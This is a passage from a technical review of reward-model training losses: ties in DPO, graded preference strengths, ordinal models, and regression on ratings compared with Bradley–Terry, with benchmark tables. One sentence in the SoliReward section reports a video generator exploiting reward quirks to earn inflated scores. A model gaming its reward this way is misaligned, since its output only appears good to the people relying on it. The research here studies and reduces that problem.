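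That last result is good evidence that broken ties do harm, but it can't show that a tie-aware loss learns anything useful from ties. In DPO the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward gap begins at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum. A policy trained only on ties therefore stays where it started. The experiment compares this untrained policy with one that DPO trained on near-arbitrary winners, and the untrained one does better.

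### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. DPO trains a policy directly, without a separate reward model, so the reward gaps in their losses are between implicit rewards.

They constructed the ties themselves. For Chinese–English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a seven-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with plain DPO on all the human comparisons. Then, for each prompt, they treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap as a tie, so 15.3% of the pairs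 became ties.

When plain DPO trained on the tied pairs, it treated the higher-scoring translation, or the summary that humans had chosen, as the winner. To test whether these labels were informative for summaries, the team swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained. The policy beat human-written summaries 60.9% of the time with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, so the labels seem to have carried little information.

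The table gives each method's best translation score, the lowest KL divergence at which it reached that score, and the win rate of its summaries at a fairly small divergence. It leaves out one plain DPO run whose BLEURT score rose because its translations were three times too long.

| Method and data | Best BLEURT score | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 63.7% | 10 |
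| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 66.6 | 18 | 57.4% | 17 |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson DPO, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 13 | 67.6% | 13 |

Adding ties hurt plain DPO on both tasks. The tie-aware versions matched DPO's best translation score while moving less than half as far from the starting model. They also produced better summaries at a given divergence, though with only 256 test summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points. If divergence didn't matter, DPO on clear pairs could do as well as any of them, with a win rate of 71.5% at a KL of 57. On a smaller French–English task, the best scores of all four methods fell between 76.4 and 76.6, so plain DPO lost almost nothing by including ties.

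The divergence is smaller because of how DPO represents a tie. When two answers have equal implicit rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting model, so every tied pair helps keep the policy close to that model. Equal scores in a separate reward model do not constrain the policy in this way, so the reduction in KL divergence may not carry over to reward models used with PPO or GRPO.

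The results on reward gaps are more relevant to reward models. On new tied translations, DPO trained on clear pairs with β at 0.1 gave implicit reward gaps that averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it scored one of two nearly equal translations much higher than the other, and which one was unpredictable. Adding ties to the training data and using the Rao–Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The resulting policy also distinguished ties from clear pairs with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for DPO trained on clear pairs. Adding the ties without changing the DPO loss raised accuracy to 67.0%, about half of the improvement.

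The Davidson runs used ν = 1, which makes them equivalent to DPO with β halved and each tie counted as half a win for each answer. Apart from the change in β, they differ from plain DPO with ties only in that the tied pairs no longer have an arbitrary winner for the network to memorize.

### Tests with three kinds of label

Guo and colleagues independently built the Rao–Kupper model into DPO and called the method TODO. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. The total stayed fixed, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear preference.

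Much of TODO's advantage appeared when there were no ties. Mistral averaged 69.3% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning before training. With clear pairs only, it averaged 71.0% after TODO and 66.2% after DPO. Replacing a fifth of the pairs with ties raised TODO's average by only 0.15 points. DPO's average rose to 70.8%, although ties should have hurt it. This suggests that its low score on clear pairs was partly due to an unlucky or unstable run. For Llama 3, the two methods were never more than 0.6 points apart.

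Without ties in the data, the Rao–Kupper loss is Bradley–Terry with a fixed margin. It still reserves probability for ties, so training widens the gaps between rewards. With the team's usual threshold of α = 0.5, a pair that annotators split 73 to 27 gets a gap of 1.28, compared with 1 under Bradley–Terry. The margin may be useful, but any benefit from it doesn't come from learning from ties.

They also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with and without 17% ties, and measured how often the policy's implicit rewards ranked clear pairs correctly:

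| Method | No ties | 17% ties | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | −1.1 |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% | +1.7 |
| TODO, α = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% | +0.9 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% | +0.3 |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% | −0.9 |

This is the most direct test of human tie labels on text, and its results favor using them. Developers usually discard ties, so the fair comparison for them is between TODO with ties and DPO without them. TODO leads by one point at its best threshold and by 0.4 points at α = 0.5. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, as the team used for UltraFeedback, one point is about the standard error of a single accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model with the same loss but leave it for future work.

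For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same prompt. The annotators chose "A wins", "B wins" or "tie" separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The team trained two reward models on a two-billion-parameter vision-language model under identical settings, one with Bradley–Terry and one with Rao–Kupper at ν = 5.

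Bradley–Terry handled clear preferences well but gave many pairs of tied videos sizeable score gaps. The Rao–Kupper model's gaps for ties clustered near zero, and its gaps for clear preferences stayed large. This matches what Chen and colleagues found for translations, although here the reward model was separate and people judged the ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) adopted the same loss and the same ν for a later video reward model. Setting ν to 5 implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues describe their choice of value as empirical. Estimating ν from the observed ties would be an easy alternative, since it adds only one parameter.

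### Whether the model or the data helps

Ties can help train a reward model without a special model of ties. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark individual videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility. They treated a pass paired with a fail as a clear preference, and two passes paired together as a tie. For ties, they used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a target of one half, which gives each video half a win.

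Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but had a much larger effect on the trained video generator. On a benchmark of how faithfully videos depict people, the generator scored 0.843 before training, 0.869 after training with the plain Bradley–Terry reward, and 0.900 with ties included. An automatic score for motion quality rose from −0.10 before training to 0.17 without ties and 0.33 with them. Lian and colleagues explain that pass–fail pairs don't limit how far apart two good videos can score, so the generator learns to exploit quirks that earn some good videos unusually high rewards. Ties pull those scores together, which gives the best video in each GRPO group a smaller advantage. Accuracy on clear pairs mostly doesn't reflect this change because it doesn't measure the gaps between good videos.

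*EditReward* (2025) keeps Bradley–Terry and enters some tied pairs twice, with opposite labels. It does this when annotators rate two edited images as equal overall but each image is better on one criterion. This is the half-win approach with twice the weight on ties, and it gave a smoother training curve and steadier gains on validation data.

These results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the labels. Half wins are equivalent to the Davidson model with ν = 1 and need no new loss, so the gains in *SoliReward* came from adding ties to Bradley–Terry. However, TODO improved results even when trained only on clear pairs, so its altered loss has an effect without ties to learn from. Rao–Kupper might still improve on half wins, because it can match the observed tie rate and pulls the scores of tied answers together more strongly when they are far apart. But when Chen and colleagues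 trained on the same pairs with Rao–Kupper and with Davidson at ν = 1, the two did about equally well. Those runs trained policies rather than separate reward models, but they give little reason to think that the particular formula matters.

Adding more ties doesn't always help. Lian and colleagues left out pairs of failed videos because one failed video can be much worse than another. Treating these pairs as ties would teach the reward model to ignore real differences in quality. The same problem could affect chatbot data if annotators use "tie" for two answers they dislike. A tie label is useful for training only if it means the answers are about equally good, so annotators need a separate way to say that both are bad.

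## Can the loss use how strongly an answer was preferred?

A tie between two answers means that the reward model should give them similar scores. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" also indicate how far apart the scores should be.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons graded on a four-point scale: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". The helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices more accurately when their preference was stronger. On its own test set, it matched them on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest.

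In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators written definitions of three grades of preference. "Slightly better" means a minor difference or a matter of taste, with both answers equally correct. "Better" means one answer is clearly superior but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" covers cases such as a correct answer compared with an incorrect one. These definitions describe how much a difference matters, which Whitfill and Slocum distinguished from how many people prefer the better answer.

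Grades are also noisy. Annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better and by how much, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.878 after the team kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped pairs that were still in dispute or averaged near zero, but removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

### Three changes to the Bradley–Terry loss

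Write d for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Developers have used the grade in three ways:

Margin: −log σ(d − m)

Scaled: −m log σ(d)

Soft label: −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The margin form comes from *Llama 2*, which used a larger m for stronger preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the difference between the two answers' ratings as m. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled form, which has the same effect as showing the model a pair m times. The soft-label form treats the grade as a probability p that the chosen answer is the preferred one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trace this form to a 2024 report from Apple and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), says that human graders disagree on about 20–30% of preference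 data. Soft labels can express this disagreement, unlike hard labels.

Suppose a model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one. The table shows each loss, and the size of its gradient with respect to each score, for a "much better" label (m = 3, p = 0.95) and a "slightly better" label (m = 1, p = 0.75).

| Loss function | Loss, "much better" | Gradient | Loss, "slightly better" | Gradient |
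|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The margin form gives a loss of 2.13 for the "much better" pair, even though the model orders the two answers correctly. A "slightly better" pair that the model gets wrong by one point has the same loss. Wang and colleagues argue that such a high loss could push the model away from correct predictions.

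The gradients show the problem more clearly than the losses do. When the model ranks this "much better" pair correctly, the gradient is 0.88 under the margin form and 0.81 under the scaled form, and both widen the gap in the right direction. If the model had ranked the pair wrong by one point, the scaled form's gradient would be 2.19, but the margin form's would be only 0.98, because it can never exceed 1. The margin form therefore pushes almost as hard to widen correct gaps as to fix serious mistakes. Because all answers share the same network weights, widening those gaps can interfere with fixing the mistakes.

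The choice of loss also affects whether a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Suppose 60% of annotators call A slightly better than B, while 40% call B much better than A. With unlimited labels, plain Bradley–Terry puts A ahead by 0.41, and the margin form puts A ahead by 0.40. The scaled form counts each strong vote three times and puts B ahead by 0.69, while soft labels put B ahead by 0.12.

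If annotators unanimously call an answer slightly better, the margin and scaled forms keep widening the gap without limit, as plain Bradley–Terry does. The soft label stops at a gap of 1.10, where σ(d) reaches 0.75. Only the soft label can therefore learn that everyone prefers an answer by a little, but it uses the same target as if a quarter of annotators disagreed.

### Evidence from large and small datasets

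*Llama 2* reported that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explained that Meta had removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin helped slightly in telling similar answers apart. It also found that soft labels did not help with this, but did reduce how much the model learned from wrong and ambiguous preferences.

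Wang and colleagues found that, with only 6,766 training pairs, the scaled form beat the plain and margin forms on RewardBench by 1.2 points. The advantage mostly disappeared when they used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the three policies scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled), each with an uncertainty of nearly three points.

A margin can come from the reward model itself instead of an annotator. In *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing chatbots, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the margin to the model's language-modelling loss on the rejected answer minus its loss on the chosen one. The margin is large when the model predicts the chosen answer much better and negative when it predicts the rejected one better, so doubtful labels have less influence. The full method agreed with human preferences about 69% of the time, compared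 with 56% for plain Bradley–Terry. Some of that gain came from an added language-modelling objective and from extra data that the model labelled itself. The baseline was also weak, at 51% to 52% on characters it had not seen in training.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three forms lack a model of how people assign grades and require developers to pick m or p by hand. They propose the ordered logit instead. Let d now be the first answer's score minus the second's. An annotator perceives d plus logistic noise, and thresholds divide the line of perceived gaps into grades. If a grade covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

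P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training learns the thresholds together with the reward model. A scale with three grades in each direction and a middle category for "about equal" needs six thresholds. If preferring A to B by some grade means the same as preferring B to A by that grade, the thresholds are symmetric around zero and only three are free.

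Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. "Slightly better" then covers perceived gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, and its loss is lowest at the midpoint, d = 1. If the model predicts a gap of 3, a gradient of magnitude 0.74 pulls the scores together, whereas plain Bradley–Terry would push them slightly further apart. A unanimous "slightly better" therefore produces a modest gap without treating any annotator as having preferred the other answer. In the earlier example of divided annotators, these thresholds put B ahead by 0.51.

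The top grade has no upper limit, so its loss is −log σ(d − 3), which is the margin loss with m = 3. The ordered logit therefore gives the same loss of 2.13 to a correctly ranked "much better" pair with a gap of 1. Unlike the margin loss, it lets training lower the threshold if 3 is too high, and it gives weaker grades an upper limit as well as a lower one. The margin loss effectively treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more".

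With only two thresholds, −α and α, the possible grades are a win for either answer and a tie. The first answer wins with probability 1 − σ(α − d) = σ(d − α), and the second with probability σ(−d − α). These are the Rao–Kupper probabilities with ν = e^α.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which does not assign probabilities to grades. It adds up a logistic loss for each threshold, which penalizes a gap on the wrong side of that threshold. For "slightly better" with the thresholds above, the gap should be above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 1.5 and 3. A prediction that is several grades off puts the gap on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the loss is larger. The paper's formula mistakenly gives a slight preference for the first answer the same interval as "about equal" and places stronger preferences for that answer one interval too low. If the code has the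 same error, it may have worsened this loss's results in the experiments.

Both losses need regularisation. If every training pair falls in its correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 moves each reward gap further from its interval's boundaries and lowers the loss, so no finite solution is optimal. Plain Bradley–Terry has the same problem when a network orders every training pair correctly. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, which also limits the rewards because the two share a scale. Without the penalty, the rewards and thresholds kept growing throughout training.

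### How much the learned thresholds help

The team trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on two datasets with human grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark that reports accuracy separately for easy, normal and hard comparisons. The table averages the results for each benchmark and counts how often each loss came first across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

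| Loss function | RM-Bench average | RewardBench average | Times best, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best averages, but its lead over the best simple alternative is 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench. In individual combinations of dataset and model, it ranges from 4.1 points ahead of the best of the three heuristics to 3.9 behind. With HelpSteer3 and Llama, it leads by only 0.3 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on RewardBench.

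These differences are hard to trust because each result comes from one random seed. The asymmetric version has only three more parameters than the symmetric one and can represent the same solution, yet it scores more than three points lower on both benchmarks. Three extra parameters are unlikely to make a model with billions of them overfit, so unstable training is a more plausible cause. If unstable training can change a score by three points, it could also produce a lead of one or two points.

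Afsharrad and colleagues found similar evidence when they shifted training labels up or down one grade at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with three quarters of them shifted, and 84.6% with all of them shifted. They attribute this robustness to thresholds that absorb systematic bias, but a shift that is equally likely to go either way is not a systematic bias. A one-grade shift can never reverse a preference, so the result suggests that benchmark accuracy depends mostly on which answer was preferred and very little on exactly how strongly.

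The method does learn something about preference strength. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Always predicting "about equal" would come within one grade on about 55% of HelpSteer2 preferences, the share that are neutral or slight.

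Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models that had used the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The resulting predictions were within one grade of the correct answer only 37% to 49% of the time, which they take as evidence that thresholds and rewards must be learned together. But always predicting "about equal" would have done better, so the threshold fitting itself probably failed. They fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models, where the score gaps were likely to be larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

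Only one experiment includes plain Bradley–Terry. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the ordered logit made 282 errors on RewardBench and Bradley–Terry made 433, a substantial improvement, though again from one seed. In those errors, the wrong answer's average lead was also 87% smaller with the ordered logit (0.50, down from 3.83), but this figure depends on the scale of the rewards, which the penalty on the thresholds keeps small. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry scores by eight would produce a similar drop without correcting any errors. The experiments did not include policy training, so they don't show whether the ordered logit's reward gaps are more useful in reinforcement learning.

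### A distribution instead of a score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades in the model's output instead of its labels. A language model reads a prompt and one answer, and the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token become a distribution over ratings. The probability of preferring the chosen answer is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's:

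P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen rates s) × P(rejected rates below s)

where the sum runs over the nine ratings. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so ordinary preference pairs are enough for training. Afterwards, the average rating serves as the reward.

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which ratings can take any value and the difference between two ratings is r₁ − r₂ plus standard logistic noise. A distribution of ratings can also represent what a single score can't, such as an answer that some readers love and others hate.

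A model that predicts a distribution of ratings for each answer can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose answer A is equally likely to rate 2, 4 or 9, B is equally likely to rate 1, 6 or 8, and C is equally likely to rate 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three average 5, so they get equal rewards if the average is used as the reward. The average can also contradict the preference the model was trained to predict. An answer with a 60% chance of rating 6 and a 40% chance of rating 1 beats an answer that always rates 5 in 60% of comparisons, although its average is only 4.

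The method's developers trained Qwen2.5 models on 130,000 preference pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in their table. They also replaced the new loss with Bradley–Terry on the same Qwen model, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. This second comparison is more useful because the Qwen model and GPT-4o differ in much more than their loss.

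Preference pairs alone don't tie the ratings to absolute quality, because the loss always pushes the chosen answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1. The developers therefore added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which direct probability towards the ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. With these labels, the four-benchmark average changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. On role-playing data with more careful human labels, the overall score rose from 64.3% to 65.4%. A Bradley–Terry model that used the same quality labels to weight its pairs reached 64.2%. The paper calls this baseline a margin loss, but the formula it gives is for the scaled loss.

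### What the grades add to Bradley–Terry

The margin, scaled, soft-label and ordered logit losses all compare answers by the difference between their individual scores, so they share some of Bradley–Terry's limits. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, and no set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences.

The ordered logit is the closest to Bradley–Terry. If its thresholds are symmetric and annotators act on even a faint preference, as when they are forced to choose between near-ties, plain Bradley–Terry would learn the same reward gaps from unlimited labels that record only which answer was preferred. Grades make it possible to learn those gaps from fewer labels.

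The number of labels that grading saves depends on the gap d between the two answers. Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about an unknown quantity, in this case d. A label that records only which answer was preferred provides σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), while even infinitely fine grades provide at most 1/3. For two equally good answers, a graded label therefore provides at most 1.33 times as much information as an ungraded one. The limit rises to 3.2 times at a gap of 2 and 7.4 times at a gap of 3. Grades mostly help to measure large gaps, where the order is already easy to learn, and they matter less as labels accumulate. This fits Meta's experience with the margin, which helped most on clearly different answers and became less useful as the dataset grew.

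## Do absolute ratings train a better reward model than comparisons?

Ratings can show whether an answer is any good, whereas graded comparisons measure only the gap between two answers. An annotator gives each answer a score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4, and a regression reward model learns to predict that score. Testing whether ratings work better than comparisons is difficult, because switching from one to the other usually changes both the labels and the loss.

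### Fitting scores to ratings

A regression reward model has the same architecture as a Bradley–Terry one. Only the loss differs:

loss = (score − rating)²

This loss is lowest when the score equals the answer's average rating. If three quarters of annotators rate an answer 4 and the rest rate it 0, the loss is lowest at a score of 3. The average doesn't depend on which other answers are in the pool, so adding near-copies of one answer can't change how the others rank, although it can with Borda scores. This is true only if annotators judge each answer on its own, and in practice they often see two side by side.

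Annotators may also rate several attributes. HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, has ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last layer of the network then outputs one score per attribute, and the loss averages the five squared errors. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning need a single number, so the developer merges the scores:

reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × coherence + w₄ × complexity + w₅ × verbosity

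The ratings don't determine the weights. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) used a grid search to find the weights that ordered the most human-labeled pairs correctly. A model trained only on ratings can therefore still depend on comparisons for its final reward.

Squared error also penalizes mistakes that have no effect on the ranking. Suppose a model's scores for two answers to the same prompt are off by e₁ and e₂. Their combined loss is

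e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ − e₂)² + ½(e₁ + e₂)²

The term with the difference measures the error in the gap between the two answers' scores, and the term with the sum measures the error in their overall level. If the ratings are 2 and 1 and the model gives scores of 3.5 and 2.5, the loss is 4.5, even though the order and the gap are right. Scores of 1.5 and 1.6 put the answers in the wrong order, but the loss is only 0.61.

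A low enough squared error guarantees a good ranking, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues. A model can misorder two answers with ratings g points apart only if its errors on them add up to at least g. This gives a simple version of the bound, in which the chance of misordering them is at most 4 × (average squared error) / g². If the typical error is half a point, the average squared error is 0.25, and the bound is 25% for answers two points apart. For answers one point apart, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

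### The benefits and costs of a fixed scale

Each score on the HelpSteer2 scale has a fixed meaning, such as 4 for perfectly helpful, 3 for mostly helpful and 0 for not helpful. A developer cleaning a training set can therefore keep every answer that scores above 3. With a Bradley–Terry model, the developer can only keep the best of several answers to each prompt, even if all of them are bad. The best Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. They recommend regression for filtering data and Bradley–Terry for reinforcement learning.

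Ratings can also record how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which Bradley–Terry learns similar reward gaps for a spelling error and for dangerous medical advice. An annotator might rate the misspelled text 3, the dangerous advice 0 and the better answer to each prompt 4, so regression would learn gaps of 1 and 4. But nothing ensures that one point is worth the same on every prompt, or that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Whitfill and Slocum collected payments, which have a common unit.

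The main drawback of absolute ratings is that they are coarse. On a five-point scale, many pairs of answers get the same rating even when one is slightly better. Ratings can also exaggerate small differences at the boundary between two grades. Lian and colleagues point out that two nearly identical videos may get a 3 and a 4.

Annotators also use scales differently. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated answers from 1 to 7. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. One person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average. If a lenient annotator rates one answer and a strict annotator rates another, the difference between the ratings partly reflects the annotators. When the same person rates both answers to a prompt, their leniency or strictness cancels out when the ratings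 are compared, but it still shifts all the ratings for that prompt up or down.

### One dataset with both kinds of label

HelpSteer2-Preference made it possible to compare ratings and preferences for the same answers. The annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer on the five attributes, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. Three to five people labeled each pair. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

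The two kinds of label mostly agreed. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings.

However, guessing could produce a figure that high. Annotators who saw no difference still had to choose, and the team kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair. If annotators picked at random which of the two was "slightly better", three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. At least three would agree 63% of the time with four annotators, and always with five.

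The team built all its reward models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings, and the Bradley–Terry models from 6,766 preference pairs. Some Bradley–Terry models started from the helpfulness-only regression model instead of the language model, so they learned from ratings first and then from preferences. Margin and Scaled are the versions of the Bradley–Terry loss that use the strength of each preference.

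| Reward model | RewardBench | Chat-Hard category |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then Margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Regression, then Scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
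| Regression, then Scaled Bradley–Terry, weights extrapolated | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then regression | 92.2 | 84.9 |
| Regression, then Scaled Bradley–Terry on ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 | 84.2 |

The team created the extrapolated model by multiplying the change in the network's weights during the Bradley–Terry stage by 1.52, with no further training. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard at the start of October 2024. The team also trained models that take both answers as input and predict which is better, but none of these scored above 90.0.

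Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley–Terry are about equally good if the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. Training on both kinds of label gave the best model, so they also conclude that the two kinds complement each other.

### How firm the scores are

A RewardBench score of about 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point. The overall score is an average of four categories, and most of the uncertainty comes from Chat-Hard, which has only 456 pairs. Regression's 0.3-point lead over Scaled Bradley–Terry is therefore too small to show that regression is better. Its 1.5-point lead over plain Bradley–Terry is more likely to be real, but it comes from only one reported model of each kind.

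The team selected its models using RewardBench, the same benchmark it reports results on, which adds to the uncertainty. For each training run, they tested up to four checkpoints and reported the highest score. They also tried three learning rates, so each figure may be the best of about 12 scores. They used RewardBench to choose the weights for the five-attribute model too, from a grid of about four million combinations, but that model still scored lower than the helpfulness-only model.

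Small changes to the data moved the scores about as much as changes to the loss. When the team removed 42 prompts that shared a phrase with RewardBench prompts, the two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Keeping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely reduced it to 92.7, and averaging all the annotations instead of the three most similar ones reduced it further to 92.3. Cleaning the labels therefore raised the score by 1.4 points, nearly as much as the gap between regression and plain Bradley–Terry.

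Some of the benchmark's labels are also questionable. GPT-4 labeled some subsets of Chat-Hard, and on those the team's best model scored 11 to 19 points below a rival model that was probably trained on GPT-4's judgments. On the human-labeled subsets, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other.

The regression and Bradley–Terry models shared prompts but trained on different amounts of data. The regression models made two passes over HelpSteer2, which has 10,000 prompts with two answers each. The Bradley–Terry models made one pass over 6,766 pairs, because the team had dropped pairs without a clear preference and a second pass caused overfitting. The regression models therefore processed about three times as many answers and used three times as much compute. Part of this difference reflects a real advantage of ratings, since two equally good answers still provide two useful labels,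 but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

The evidence for two-stage training is mixed. Starting from the regression model improved all three versions of Bradley–Terry, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. But for a developer who already has the regression model, only the Scaled version made the second stage worthwhile, raising the score from 93.0 to 93.7. Extrapolation then added an even smaller gain, which the team found by trying nearly 30 factors.

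In the most informative control, the pairs came from converted ratings, while the two stages and the Scaled loss stayed the same. The second stage then added nothing, and the model scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 with the new preference labels. If that 0.8-point difference is real, the gain came from the new labels and not from the Bradley–Terry loss.

The low score for the reverse order, 92.2, is weak evidence about which labels should come first, because the regression stage began with very large losses. Bradley–Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. A score of −15 for an answer rated 3, for example, has a squared error of 324. Rescaling the scores or starting with a new output layer would have avoided this.

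### What the policies can tell

Wang and colleagues used their highest-scoring reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and with the older, simpler REINFORCE algorithm. Their version of REINFORCE samples four answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. On Arena Hard, the model scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE. The reward model, which had learned from both ratings and comparisons, was the same in both runs, so the 26-point difference came from the choice of algorithm.

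A further PPO run with an older regression reward model produced a policy that scored only 49.3. This doesn't show that regression produces worse policies, because the runs differed in other ways. The older reward model used Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, learned only from ratings, and scored 88.8 on RewardBench. Its policy also had one round of PPO, while the other policy had two, because a second round didn't improve the older model's policy. The team didn't train a policy with the helpfulness-only regression model, which would have been the natural comparison with Scaled Bradley–Terry.

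The DPO runs are a better test of the labels. The team kept the loss and the hyperparameter search the same, and trained one policy on the human preferences and another on ratings converted into pairs:

| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| DPO on human preferences | 52.8 | 40.4 |
| DPO on converted ratings | 47.7 | 32.6 |

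The preferences did better by 5.1 and 7.8 points, well beyond the sampling error. However, both policies scored lower on Arena Hard than the model they started from. The result shows that a developer who plans to use a pairwise loss should collect comparisons directly. It is not evidence for or against regression, because turning ratings into pairs discards what makes ratings useful.

### Forty smaller models

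Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each one by regression on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and, separately, with plain Bradley–Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the models and led by an average of 13 points across all 40.

| Base model | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
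| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
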